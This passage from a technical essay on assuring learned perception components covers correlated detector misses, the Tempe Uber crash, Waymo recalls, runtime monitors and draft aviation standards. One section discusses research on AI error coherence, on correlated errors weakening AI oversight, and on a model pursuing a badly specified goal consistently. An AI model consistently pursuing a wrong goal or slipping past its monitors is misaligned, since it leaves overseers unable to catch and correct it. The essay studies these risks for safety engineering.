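Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of them. The car hits her only if the detector misses her ten times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that ten given frames are all misses is:

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

Now suppose that after one miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9. The detector still misses 1% of frames overall, but the probability becomes:

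0.01 × 0.9⁹ = 0.0039, or about 0.004

Both detectors would get the same score on a test that counts missed frames. In an hour of footage with a pedestrian always in view, each would miss about 360 of 36,000 frames. The first would miss nearly all of these one at a time. The second would miss them in about 36 gaps averaging one second, and about 14 of those would last at least a second.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
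|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 80% | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 99% | 9.1 × 10⁻³ |

Halving the second detector's overall miss rate would halve the risk to 0.0019. Lowering the probability of a repeat from 90% to 80% would reduce the risk more, even if the overall miss rate stayed at 1%.

Real networks are likely to resemble the second detector because successive frames show nearly the same scene, as with Pai's taxiway signs. A fixed repeat probability is a simplification, because a network may miss one person in every frame and detect another in every frame.

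### From missed frames to collisions

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of such gaps in a simulator. The researchers replaced the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving program, with a model that output the true surroundings plus chosen errors. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light, and the lead vehicle disappeared from the car's perception and reappeared at random. The researchers varied the frequency of these gaps and their average length, up to ten seconds, and ran each setting at least 30 times.

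Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates did not reduce them further. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect, and even with a low detection rate the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short. The 75% threshold applies only to this program and scenario, and the researchers invented the error patterns instead of measuring them on a real detector. The simulation still shows that a detection rate alone cannot establish whether a detector is good enough for braking.

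Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, went a step further and calculated how often perception errors would lead to collisions. Their basic formula is:

Collision rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation

They applied it to German motorways, where human drivers have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. Drone recordings showed that drivers spend about 20% of their time in situations where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. To go a million hours between severe collisions, an automated car could therefore make only one dangerous miss per 200,000 hours in those situations.

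The researchers also tested a lidar detector, which uses laser measurements, on 1.4 hours of recordings. It made three dangerous misses lasting 17 frames in total. They counted every frame as a separate error, which gave 12.1 errors per hour and a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would give a collision about every 2.3 hours, an interval almost six times as long. Neither figure predicts how often a real car would crash, because this was an academic detector with a single type of sensor and the calculation assumed that the vehicle ahead was standing still.

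Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that, over 1,000 frames, their method treats one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the consequences could be very different. Duration also matters for false alarms, which in their traffic data could cause a serious rear-end collision only if they lasted more than a second and kept the car braking hard.

Members of the same team later used a larger model in which the car can overlook a hazard for a while and then detect it late (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*). At higher speeds away from intersections, the average delay was 0.8 seconds. If perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1% in the model. Failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, had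 a much larger effect in the settings they tried.

That comparison favours perception, because the experiment on perception failures assumed that the car eventually detected every hazard and could not crash before then. This assumption excludes a network that misses a stationary lorry until impact. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports that, in a simulated attack on lidar sensors, losing sight of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of motorway runs.

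### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds, never understood

Perception can also fail persistently even when the sensors detect the object throughout. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the Uber crash in Tempe. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when its system detected a woman pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. At that speed, she was roughly 110 metres away, and a car braking hard can stop in about 25 metres. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

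IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* explains that the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. The victim was not near one, so the software switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would travel in the neighbouring lane, in the same direction as the car.

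According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system also reset its tracking with each new classification. A program needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving. Each reset discarded the earlier positions, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Throughout the approach, the system would have passed a test that checked only whether it had detected an object ahead.

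Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this error in their simulator with a pedestrian crossing the road. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the probability of losing the track approached 50%, the program could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Frequent, brief interruptions were easier to handle in the car-following scenario because the lead vehicle was already in the car's path and the program did not need to predict where it would go.

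Uber's replacement for Volvo's braking system also gave less protection than the original, because it relied on the human operator to intervene when a collision was imminent. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

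In aviation terms, her inattention resembled a latent failure. She was distracted throughout the trip, but this did no harm until the software made an error and she needed to intervene. The error then lasted long enough to make her lapse fatal.

### One error in 3,067 cars

An error can also repeat across a fleet. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported a fault in its driverless taxis to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but sometimes drove on before the lights went off or the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect.

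Two functions combined to cause this behaviour. One was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and had not caused it before. The other predicted what other road users would do, and a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it made those predictions. After the change, the software could determine that a car waiting behind a school bus was in the way and should move. Waymo did not state in the filing whether the prediction method was learned, but a learned model installed in every car would spread an error in the same way.

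| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident, found through Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such incidents and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |

The error therefore remained in at least part of the fleet for 56 days after the first known incident. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

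This exposure is unusual compared with that from random hardware failures. If each car drove ten hours a day during those 56 days, the fleet would have driven about 1.7 million hours. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the ISO 26262 limit for ASIL C, random hardware failures would violate a given safety goal 0.17 times on average across the fleet. The software error, by contrast, was present in every car from the day that car received the release.

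A system can have a good average record and still make such an error. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, it covers very few encounters with stopped school buses, so it provides little evidence about how the cars behave around them.

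Shared software also makes correction faster, since Waymo could update every car within 12 days. Bishop's argument about removing faults after their first failure depends on this kind of correction. But Waymo did not fix the problem immediately after the first recorded incident, and its cars continued to pass school buses while engineers looked for the cause. On 5 December, more than two weeks after the last car received the update, Axios reported a demand that Waymo stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law.

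Other recalls have followed the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers an earlier software defect that Waymo estimated was present in all 1,212 recalled vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles.

### Several models as redundant channels

A designer might try to prevent repeated errors by adding a second, different model. As with any redundant pair, the benefit depends on how often the second fails when the first does.

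Knight and Leveson found that having separate teams write ordinary programs does not ensure that the programs fail independently. Learned models can also share errors through their training data. Two companies may train on the same public images, in which labellers overlooked some people, or on different sets of images that both contain few wheelchair users.

Two redundant models can fail together more often even after each becomes more accurate. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies, including *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that the errors of AI models become very similar as the models grow larger and more capable. Suppose two models are each wrong in 10% of cases and share 20% of their errors, so both are wrong in 2% of cases. If each model's error rate then falls to 4% but the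 models share 60% of their errors, both are wrong in 2.4% of cases.

A simple comparison between the models would catch only some of these cases, because it raises no alarm when both give the same wrong answer. Developers therefore need to measure how often the second model is wrong on the cases the first gets wrong, and how often the two wrong answers match. Neither rate can be calculated from the models' separate error rates.

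The same problem affects methods for making AI systems safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes how AI safety researchers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which combines several protections so that some can fail without causing harm. Each technique has failure modes, conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing. If every technique fails under the same condition, adding more of them gives no protection against it.

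### Consistent and erratic errors

Hägele and colleagues studied whether the errors of language models are consistent or erratic. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much the individual answers differ from that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

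Consider a question with four options, of which A is correct. Each answer can be written as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Using squared distances, the results for four invented models are:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| B in 90% of attempts, A in 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
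| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A in 90% of attempts, the others equally often | 0.013 | 0.187 | 93% |

The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a distance based on probabilities instead, but squared distances gave the same overall pattern. The researchers tested models available in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions and repairs to real software, which automatic tests checked.

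The clearest result was that errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although their accuracy was about the same.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

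From these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI systems to cause occasional "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but becomes distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly. A model trained towards the wrong goal could pursue it more consistently as it improved, and the experiments did not test this.

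Critics have questioned both the measurement and the forecast. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the blogger RobertM objects that variance's share of the error doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, as the last row of the table illustrates, yet it would almost always do what it was trying to do. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make more of them seem plausible, so the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models.

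Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied to RobertM that high variance with low bias would still be better, because bad behaviour would then be less likely to be "coherent across time and space". On this view, the main reason to fear an error is that it persists and repeats across copies.

### Which errors redundancy removes

Safety standards suggest another reply to the forecast of industrial accidents. Aircraft, industrial plants and cars built to these standards already have protection against a single erratic action, so errors that persist or repeat should be the greater concern. None of the critics above makes this argument. It is an inference from requirements such as the one Bloomfield and Rushby cite, that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

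In the nuclear example, a lapse by the AI should trigger a separate protection system that shuts down the reactor. If that system fails on one demand in 1,000, 999 of 1,000 lapses end in a shutdown. A meltdown can happen only if the protection system has already failed or the cause of the lapse also disables it.

Repeated errors matter most when the safeguard is to run the same model several times. Suppose a system acts only if three attempts give the same answer. An error that occurs at random in 1% of attempts passes this check at most once in a million checks. An error that the model makes every time in 1% of situations passes in all of those situations, which is at least 10,000 times as often.

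Hägele and colleagues measured a similar effect by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. If 90% of a model's error is variance and 10% is bias, averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 3% of the original error. The bias is unchanged and makes up more than three-quarters of the error that remains. This kind of redundancy therefore leaves mostly consistent errors, even if most of the model's original errors are erratic.

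Erratic errors can still be dangerous in three situations. The first is when they happen often. If an AI makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes a year and its protection fails on one demand in 1,000, the plant will have one accident a year on average. The calculation is the same for consistent errors if the protection fails independently of them.

In the second case, nobody has built another barrier. An AI agent with permission to delete a company's records could delete them with one erratic action. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging several attempts is often impractical for such agents, because they cannot undo an action and try again.

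Third, an erratic error can become persistent. Suppose an agent running a plant misreads a pressure limit at the start of a shift and uses the wrong value for the next 200 decisions. On another run it might read the limit correctly, so the method would count much of the error as variance, even though the error lasts the plant's whole shift. In a reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors proposed the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency" and confirmed that the study did not examine whether errors within a single run are correlated. The paper therefore leaves open how long an agent's error lasts, which a safety engineer would need to know.

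### Gradual drift

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that dividing errors into bias and variance leaves out a third kind of failure, which she calls epistemic drift. The model remains consistent and passes its usual tests while its answers gradually move away from reality. Each update or round of further training may shift it a little. The method of Hägele and colleagues needs a known correct answer for each question, so Kinne argues that it cannot reveal drift in open-ended work where no such answers exist.

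Kinne's evidence for drift is weak. She cites a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US regulator, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices that had not undergone clinical trials were overrepresented among those recalled. This pattern suggests defects that were present from the start rather than a slow decline. Kinne also has a commercial interest, because she founded a venture that is developing a way to detect drift.

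The mechanism is still plausible, because small declines can add up even when every update passes its test. Suppose a carmaker updates its pedestrian detector every month, and each update raises the miss rate at night by 0.1 percentage points. If the release test accepts any result within 0.2 points of the previous version, every update passes, but after two years the miss rate is 2.4 points higher. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline, as long as the test images still resembled the streets where the cars drive.

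## Placing a checker or a backup around a learned component

Engineers usually deal with the errors of a learned component by letting it act but relying for safety on a simpler part that they can develop under the existing rules. In a driverless car, for example, a network could choose the speed and path while a small conventional program monitors the gap ahead and can apply the brakes on its own.

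Aviation engineers call this runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that runtime assurance is meant to limit what the learned controller may do, not to make the controller itself verifiable. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally a way to test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems.

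### From the untrusted function to the backup

The pattern has four parts, which act in this order:

1. The untrusted function proposes an action. Here, a network that has missed a stalled car proposes to continue at 72 km/h.
2. A monitor checks the proposal, the network's inputs or both, using sensor data that engineers trust.
3. If the check fails, a switch disconnects the network from the controls.
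4. An assured backup takes over and stops the car.

If a failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup need development assurance level A. Under current aviation practice, as described in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, the network itself would still need at least level C. The monitor must also correctly detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and no network failure may disable the monitor. Isolating the monitor from the network could meet the last requirement, but it is unclear whether anyone can meet the others with a neural network.

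The industrial and automotive standards set lower requirements for the network. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) explain in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the monitor can take over the SIL or ASIL of the learned component. If the two are sufficiently independent, the network counts as not safety-related and needs only ordinary quality management, as when ASIL D is split into D and QM.

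### What the pattern depends on

The monitor has to raise the alarm while the backup can still recover the system, so designers need to know which states the backup can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as the main constraint on safe switching. If designers underestimate this set of states, the backup takes over needlessly. The system can instead calculate during operation whether recovery is still possible, but a small onboard computer may not finish in time.

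The monitor and switch must not become single points of failure themselves. A switch stuck in the "network" position is a latent failure, because the car drives normally until it needs the backup. A start-up test can find this failure. A switch that triggers for no reason can by itself cause hard braking in front of a lorry, so it also needs protection against false activation.

Shared software can also make the network and the monitor less separate. If one program cleans up the camera images for both, a mistake in that program could cause errors in both, so the program needs the same assurance level as the monitor.

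### A timing example

Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) when the network overlooks a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead. All figures in this example are illustrative. Without intervention the car hits the obstacle after 2.25 seconds, which is the fault-tolerant time interval. The monitor has much less time than that, because braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres:

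Time left before braking must begin = (45 − 20² ÷ (2 × 8)) ÷ 20 = 1.0 second

The monitor receives a lidar scan every 0.1 seconds. To avoid false alarms, it waits until three scans in a row contradict the network, which takes 0.3 seconds. Processing takes another 0.02 seconds, switching takes 0.05 and building up brake pressure takes 0.2, for a total of 0.57 seconds.

| Design and road | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance | Result |
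|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 3 scans, dry road | 0.57 s | 11.4 m | 25 m | Stops 8.6 m before the obstacle |
| Alarm after 10 scans, dry road | 1.27 s | 25.4 m | 25 m | Hits it at 33 km/h |
| Alarm after 3 scans, wet road (5 m/s²) | 0.57 s | 11.4 m | 40 m | Hits it at 29 km/h |

Waiting for more scans reduces false alarms but leaves less time to brake. On the wet road, no improvement to the switch would be enough, because the car has only 0.25 seconds before it must brake. Driving at 65 km/h would solve the problem, so the network's maximum speed has to be based on what the monitor can do.

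### When the checker also has to recognise things

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) identifies a more basic difficulty. It divides an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses the model to decide what to do. Conventional software can check an action against the model. But if perception misses a pedestrian, the model won't include her, and the check will approve a path that would hit her.

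Some checkers need only simple measurements. For example, a checker that keeps a drone inside a fixed block of airspace can rely on an ordinary navigation system. Designers can change the task to make a simple checker possible, for instance by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track. But in mixed traffic, the checker has to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and it may need machine learning to do so. In that case the checker lacks a complete specification, just like the network it checks, and may miss the same pedestrian that the network misses.

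Radar-based emergency braking doesn't rely on machine learning, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby also present a contrary view that the cause hardly matters in the last second, since the car can only brake or swerve.

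A checker without learning can at least have a known range. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a program that groups lidar points by their geometry. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers a 1-metre-tall obstacle within 45 metres, but a 0.5-metre-tall obstacle only within 20 metres. With the 0.57-second delay and a dry road, the car could stop for the taller obstacle from about 80 km/h and for the shorter one from 50 km/h.

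The guarantee applies only when the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road, as happened in Tempe.

The earlier version of this checker also braked for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. Bansal and colleagues reduce this unnecessary braking by giving the checker the lane markings that the network detects. They prove that the original guarantee still holds if only obstacle detection fails, and they rule out using any output on which the network's obstacle detection depends. But to establish independence, they check only whether one function feeds the other. ISO 26262 also requires that the functions have no common causes of failure. Low sun, for example, could spoil both lane-marking and obstacle detection, and the checker might then dismiss an obstacle in the car's own lane.

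### Bloomfield and Rushby's remedies

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures, including these:

| What surrounds the learned perception and action | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A conventional backup with its own simple sensing | Yes, as far as simple sensing covers the dangers |
| A conventional check on actions that uses the network's model of the surroundings | No, because the model may be wrong |
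| A conventional check on actions that uses a model from a second learned perception system | No, because either model may be wrong |
| Two learned perception systems that build one shared model, and a check on actions | Weakly |
| Two learned perception systems, a check on actions and a conventional backup | Yes, and the backup acts less often |

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure probabilities of two perception systems, because some inputs are hard for both, as with separately written programs. They give learned checkers a more modest role, modelled on nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a learned safety layer might change lanes to avoid an unidentified object, so that the crude backup doesn't have to brake hard for what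 may be a cardboard box.

Suppose the main network creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the conventional backup fails independently on one demand in 10,000. The accident rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. A learned safety layer that resolves 90% of the situations would reduce emergency stops to one in 10,000 hours. It might also reduce the accident rate to 10⁻⁸ per hour, but only if the situations it misses are no harder for the backup than the ones it resolves. An engineer who claims only 10⁻⁷ does not need that assumption, provided the extra layer creates no new dangers.

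Another proposal is to predict what the sensors should report next and treat a large mismatch as a warning. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes from view, the system could infer that another vehicle is hiding it and slow down. But this check would miss a consistent error. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system unable to detect white lorries against clouds would predict no lorry, interpret its sensor data as showing none, and find no mismatch.

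Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several conventional backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, which they call a micro-ODD. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is specified to work. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway backup could use cameras to look further ahead and slow down early. An additional detector would have to recognise the conditions and select the right backup. They think this task may be simple enough to assure, but the whole arrangement depends on it.

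### What monitors catch in tests

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) tested two simple checks on a car's list of surrounding objects. One compares each object's position with raw lidar measurements, and the other examines whether the object's movement is physically plausible. The tests used correct object lists from a simulator, with errors added.

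| Added error | Lidar comparison | Movement check |
|---|---|---|
| Position wrong now and then | Catches about 90% or more of larger errors | Catches over 95% of errors above 0.4 m |
| Position wrong all the time | Catches over 90% of errors above 0.4 to 0.7 m, depending on resolution | Catches none |
| Speed wrong now and then | Cannot detect it | Reliable above 2 m/s |
| Speed wrong all the time | Cannot detect it | Reliable only above 6 m/s |

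The movement check looks for inconsistency, so it became less effective as errors lasted longer. Buerkle and colleagues consider a speed error of about 3 m/s critical because it can make a moving pedestrian appear to stand still. A constant error of 4 m/s could pass both checks. The lidar comparison took 18 milliseconds on a small processor of the kind that could meet an ASIL, so computing time need not be an obstacle.

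The movement check's false alarm rate stayed below five in 1,000. If that rate applied to each object at every check, ten checks a second could still produce a false alarm for each object as often as every 20 seconds. A designer would have to require several alarms in a row, which would cause the delay described in the timing example.

Many newer monitors look for signs that the network is in a situation it may not handle reliably. An out-of-distribution monitor flags inputs that differ from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates runways in images from a landing aircraft. The out-of-distribution monitor measured image properties such as brightness and saturation, the second checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the specified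 limits, and the third examined the network's internal values. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images, by a strict standard that also counts a poorly placed box around the runway as an error.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
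| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19.1% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 3.9% of all images, almost as many as the monitor caught. The monitor of internal values did about twice as well as chance.

The out-of-distribution monitor was better at detecting damaged images, but not at detecting which of them the network got wrong. When the researchers added slight random noise, it caught every error but also rejected nearly every correct result. With moderate frosted-glass distortion, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught only 6.0%. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

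Missed objects are especially hard to detect because the network produces no output for them that a checker could examine. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor on the internal values of a lidar detector over four successive frames. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. This happened in 15% of the test frames.

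| Share of error frames caught | Share of good frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

A comparable monitor that looked at single frames gave false alarms on 81.8% of good frames when it caught 95% of the errors, so the added history helped only a little. In 1,000 frames, the better monitor would raise about 790 alarms, about 640 of them false. A car that braked at every alarm could hardly drive. Yatbaz and colleagues present the better monitor as a low-cost supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

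Some monitors use knowledge from outside the component they check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, to help predict when a detector has missed a person. This may reveal errors that the detector's own values don't show, but it makes the monitor another learned component that engineers cannot assure under the existing rules.

Checking one input at a time is also not enough to detect drift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring over different periods to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot.

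### A runway-alignment system at level A

In the FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate channel. In each channel, an input filter blocks images unlike the training data, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

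The safety assessment rates both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so the system needs level A. It traces both conditions to the networks. Slight distortion of an image could make a network give a wrong position, which contributes to incorrect steering. If the filter blocks an unusual image, the network gives no position, which contributes to loss of steering. A stricter filter therefore makes incorrect steering less likely but loss of steering more likely, unless a different channel can continue to steer.

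Paul and colleagues also recognise that a network may give a wrong answer for a normal image, and that its own channel cannot detect this. They require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At an assumed ten cycles a second, this would take one second, during which an aircraft rolling at 40 metres per second with a heading error of two degrees would move 1.4 metres sideways.

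As written, the rule raises no alarm if two channels agree on the same wrong position. The study's requirements do not call for different networks or training data in the three channels. The example network was trained on about 179,000 simulated images, and its squared error was four to six times as large at night as by day. Three cameras facing the same dark runway could therefore become unreliable at the same time.

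A person or backup system must also be able to take control when the alarm goes off. The study describes one version in which a person can override the autopilot and another with no person, but specifies no separate steering backup for the second. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define unusual images for the filter, how to assign failure probabilities to networks and how to detect network failures reliably in operation.

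### People as the backup

Since the 737 MAX accidents, aircraft designers may rely on the crew only if the system gives a warning that pilots will recognise and can act on in time. Even then, they may not treat crew action as tolerance of design errors.

When a learned detector misses a pedestrian, it normally gives no warning, so the operator has to act as both monitor and backup. In some uses there may be no such operator. Paul and colleagues suggest that automatic landing could help when pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

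A fallback driver is a weaker backup than an airline crew. Pilots train for specific failures and usually work in pairs, while most drivers have never practised taking over from an automated system. Drivers also have less time to react. In the timing example, the car had to start braking within one second, so a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake would hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

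A system that drives well for months also gives its driver little reason to stay attentive, so an ASIL that assumes an attentive driver can become less justified as the network improves. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could detect inattention and trigger a warning before the network makes an error. If the driver ignores the warning, the car still needs an automatic way to stop safely.

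## What the AI-specific standards add, and what they leave out

A monitor or backup can contain some of a network's errors, but engineers still have to decide how good the network must be and what evidence would show that it is good enough. Standards committees in all three industries have worked on both questions. The car industry has published its documents, while the main aviation and industrial ones were still drafts in early December 2026.

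### Aviation: rules for the learned part

The planned aviation standard is numbered ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A joint committee has worked on the subject since 2019, beginning with the statement of concerns about existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides that the committee presented to the FAA in August 2025, describes the seventh draft.

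The committee has left the process for aircraft and systems unchanged. Engineers still begin with a functional hazard assessment and have to show that no single failure is catastrophic. The new rules apply at a lower level, to a machine-learning constituent. A constituent is one or more trained models plus the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". In Pai's taxiway warning system, the constituent might include the code that shrinks each camera image, the network, and the code that turns its output into "sign" or "no sign". The program that counts positive results could remain ordinary software.

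Engineers need to assess these pieces together because a network can pass its tests and then perform worse once installed in the aircraft. Suppose developers train it on powerful computers and then round its weights to fit a small avionics processor. Its miss rate might rise from 2.0% to 2.6%, even though the software and the hardware each meet their own requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains that checks on individual items cannot reveal such a difference. Engineers have to compare the installed network with the trained one in the wider system.

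Learning assurance is the equivalent of development assurance for a component trained on data. EASA defines it as planned, systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also reach a specified level of performance, handle new data and tolerate disturbances in its input. Developers write requirements for the component, collect and check the data, then train and verify the model. They then implement the trained model under the existing standards for software and electronic hardware.

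The first issue will cover only models that developers train in advance on labelled examples and that do not change in service. It will go no higher than development assurance level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the aviation authorities, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The first issue will also exclude security and human factors.

SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE invited outside comments that August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists the committee's next meeting for 7 December. Supporting reports on example applications and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns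 from rewards for its actions, are due in June 2027.

### What a level C network may do

Level C is enough for a function whose worst failure condition is major. The level-allocation options for independent elements could also give a level C network a part in more critical functions:

| Worst failure condition | Level of the whole function | Possible role for a level C network |
|---|---|---|
| Major | C | Performs the function alone |
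| Hazardous | B | Works with one level B element, or with another level C element |
| Catastrophic | A | Works with one level A element, or with two level B elements |

Under these options, a network could never be the only protection against a catastrophe.

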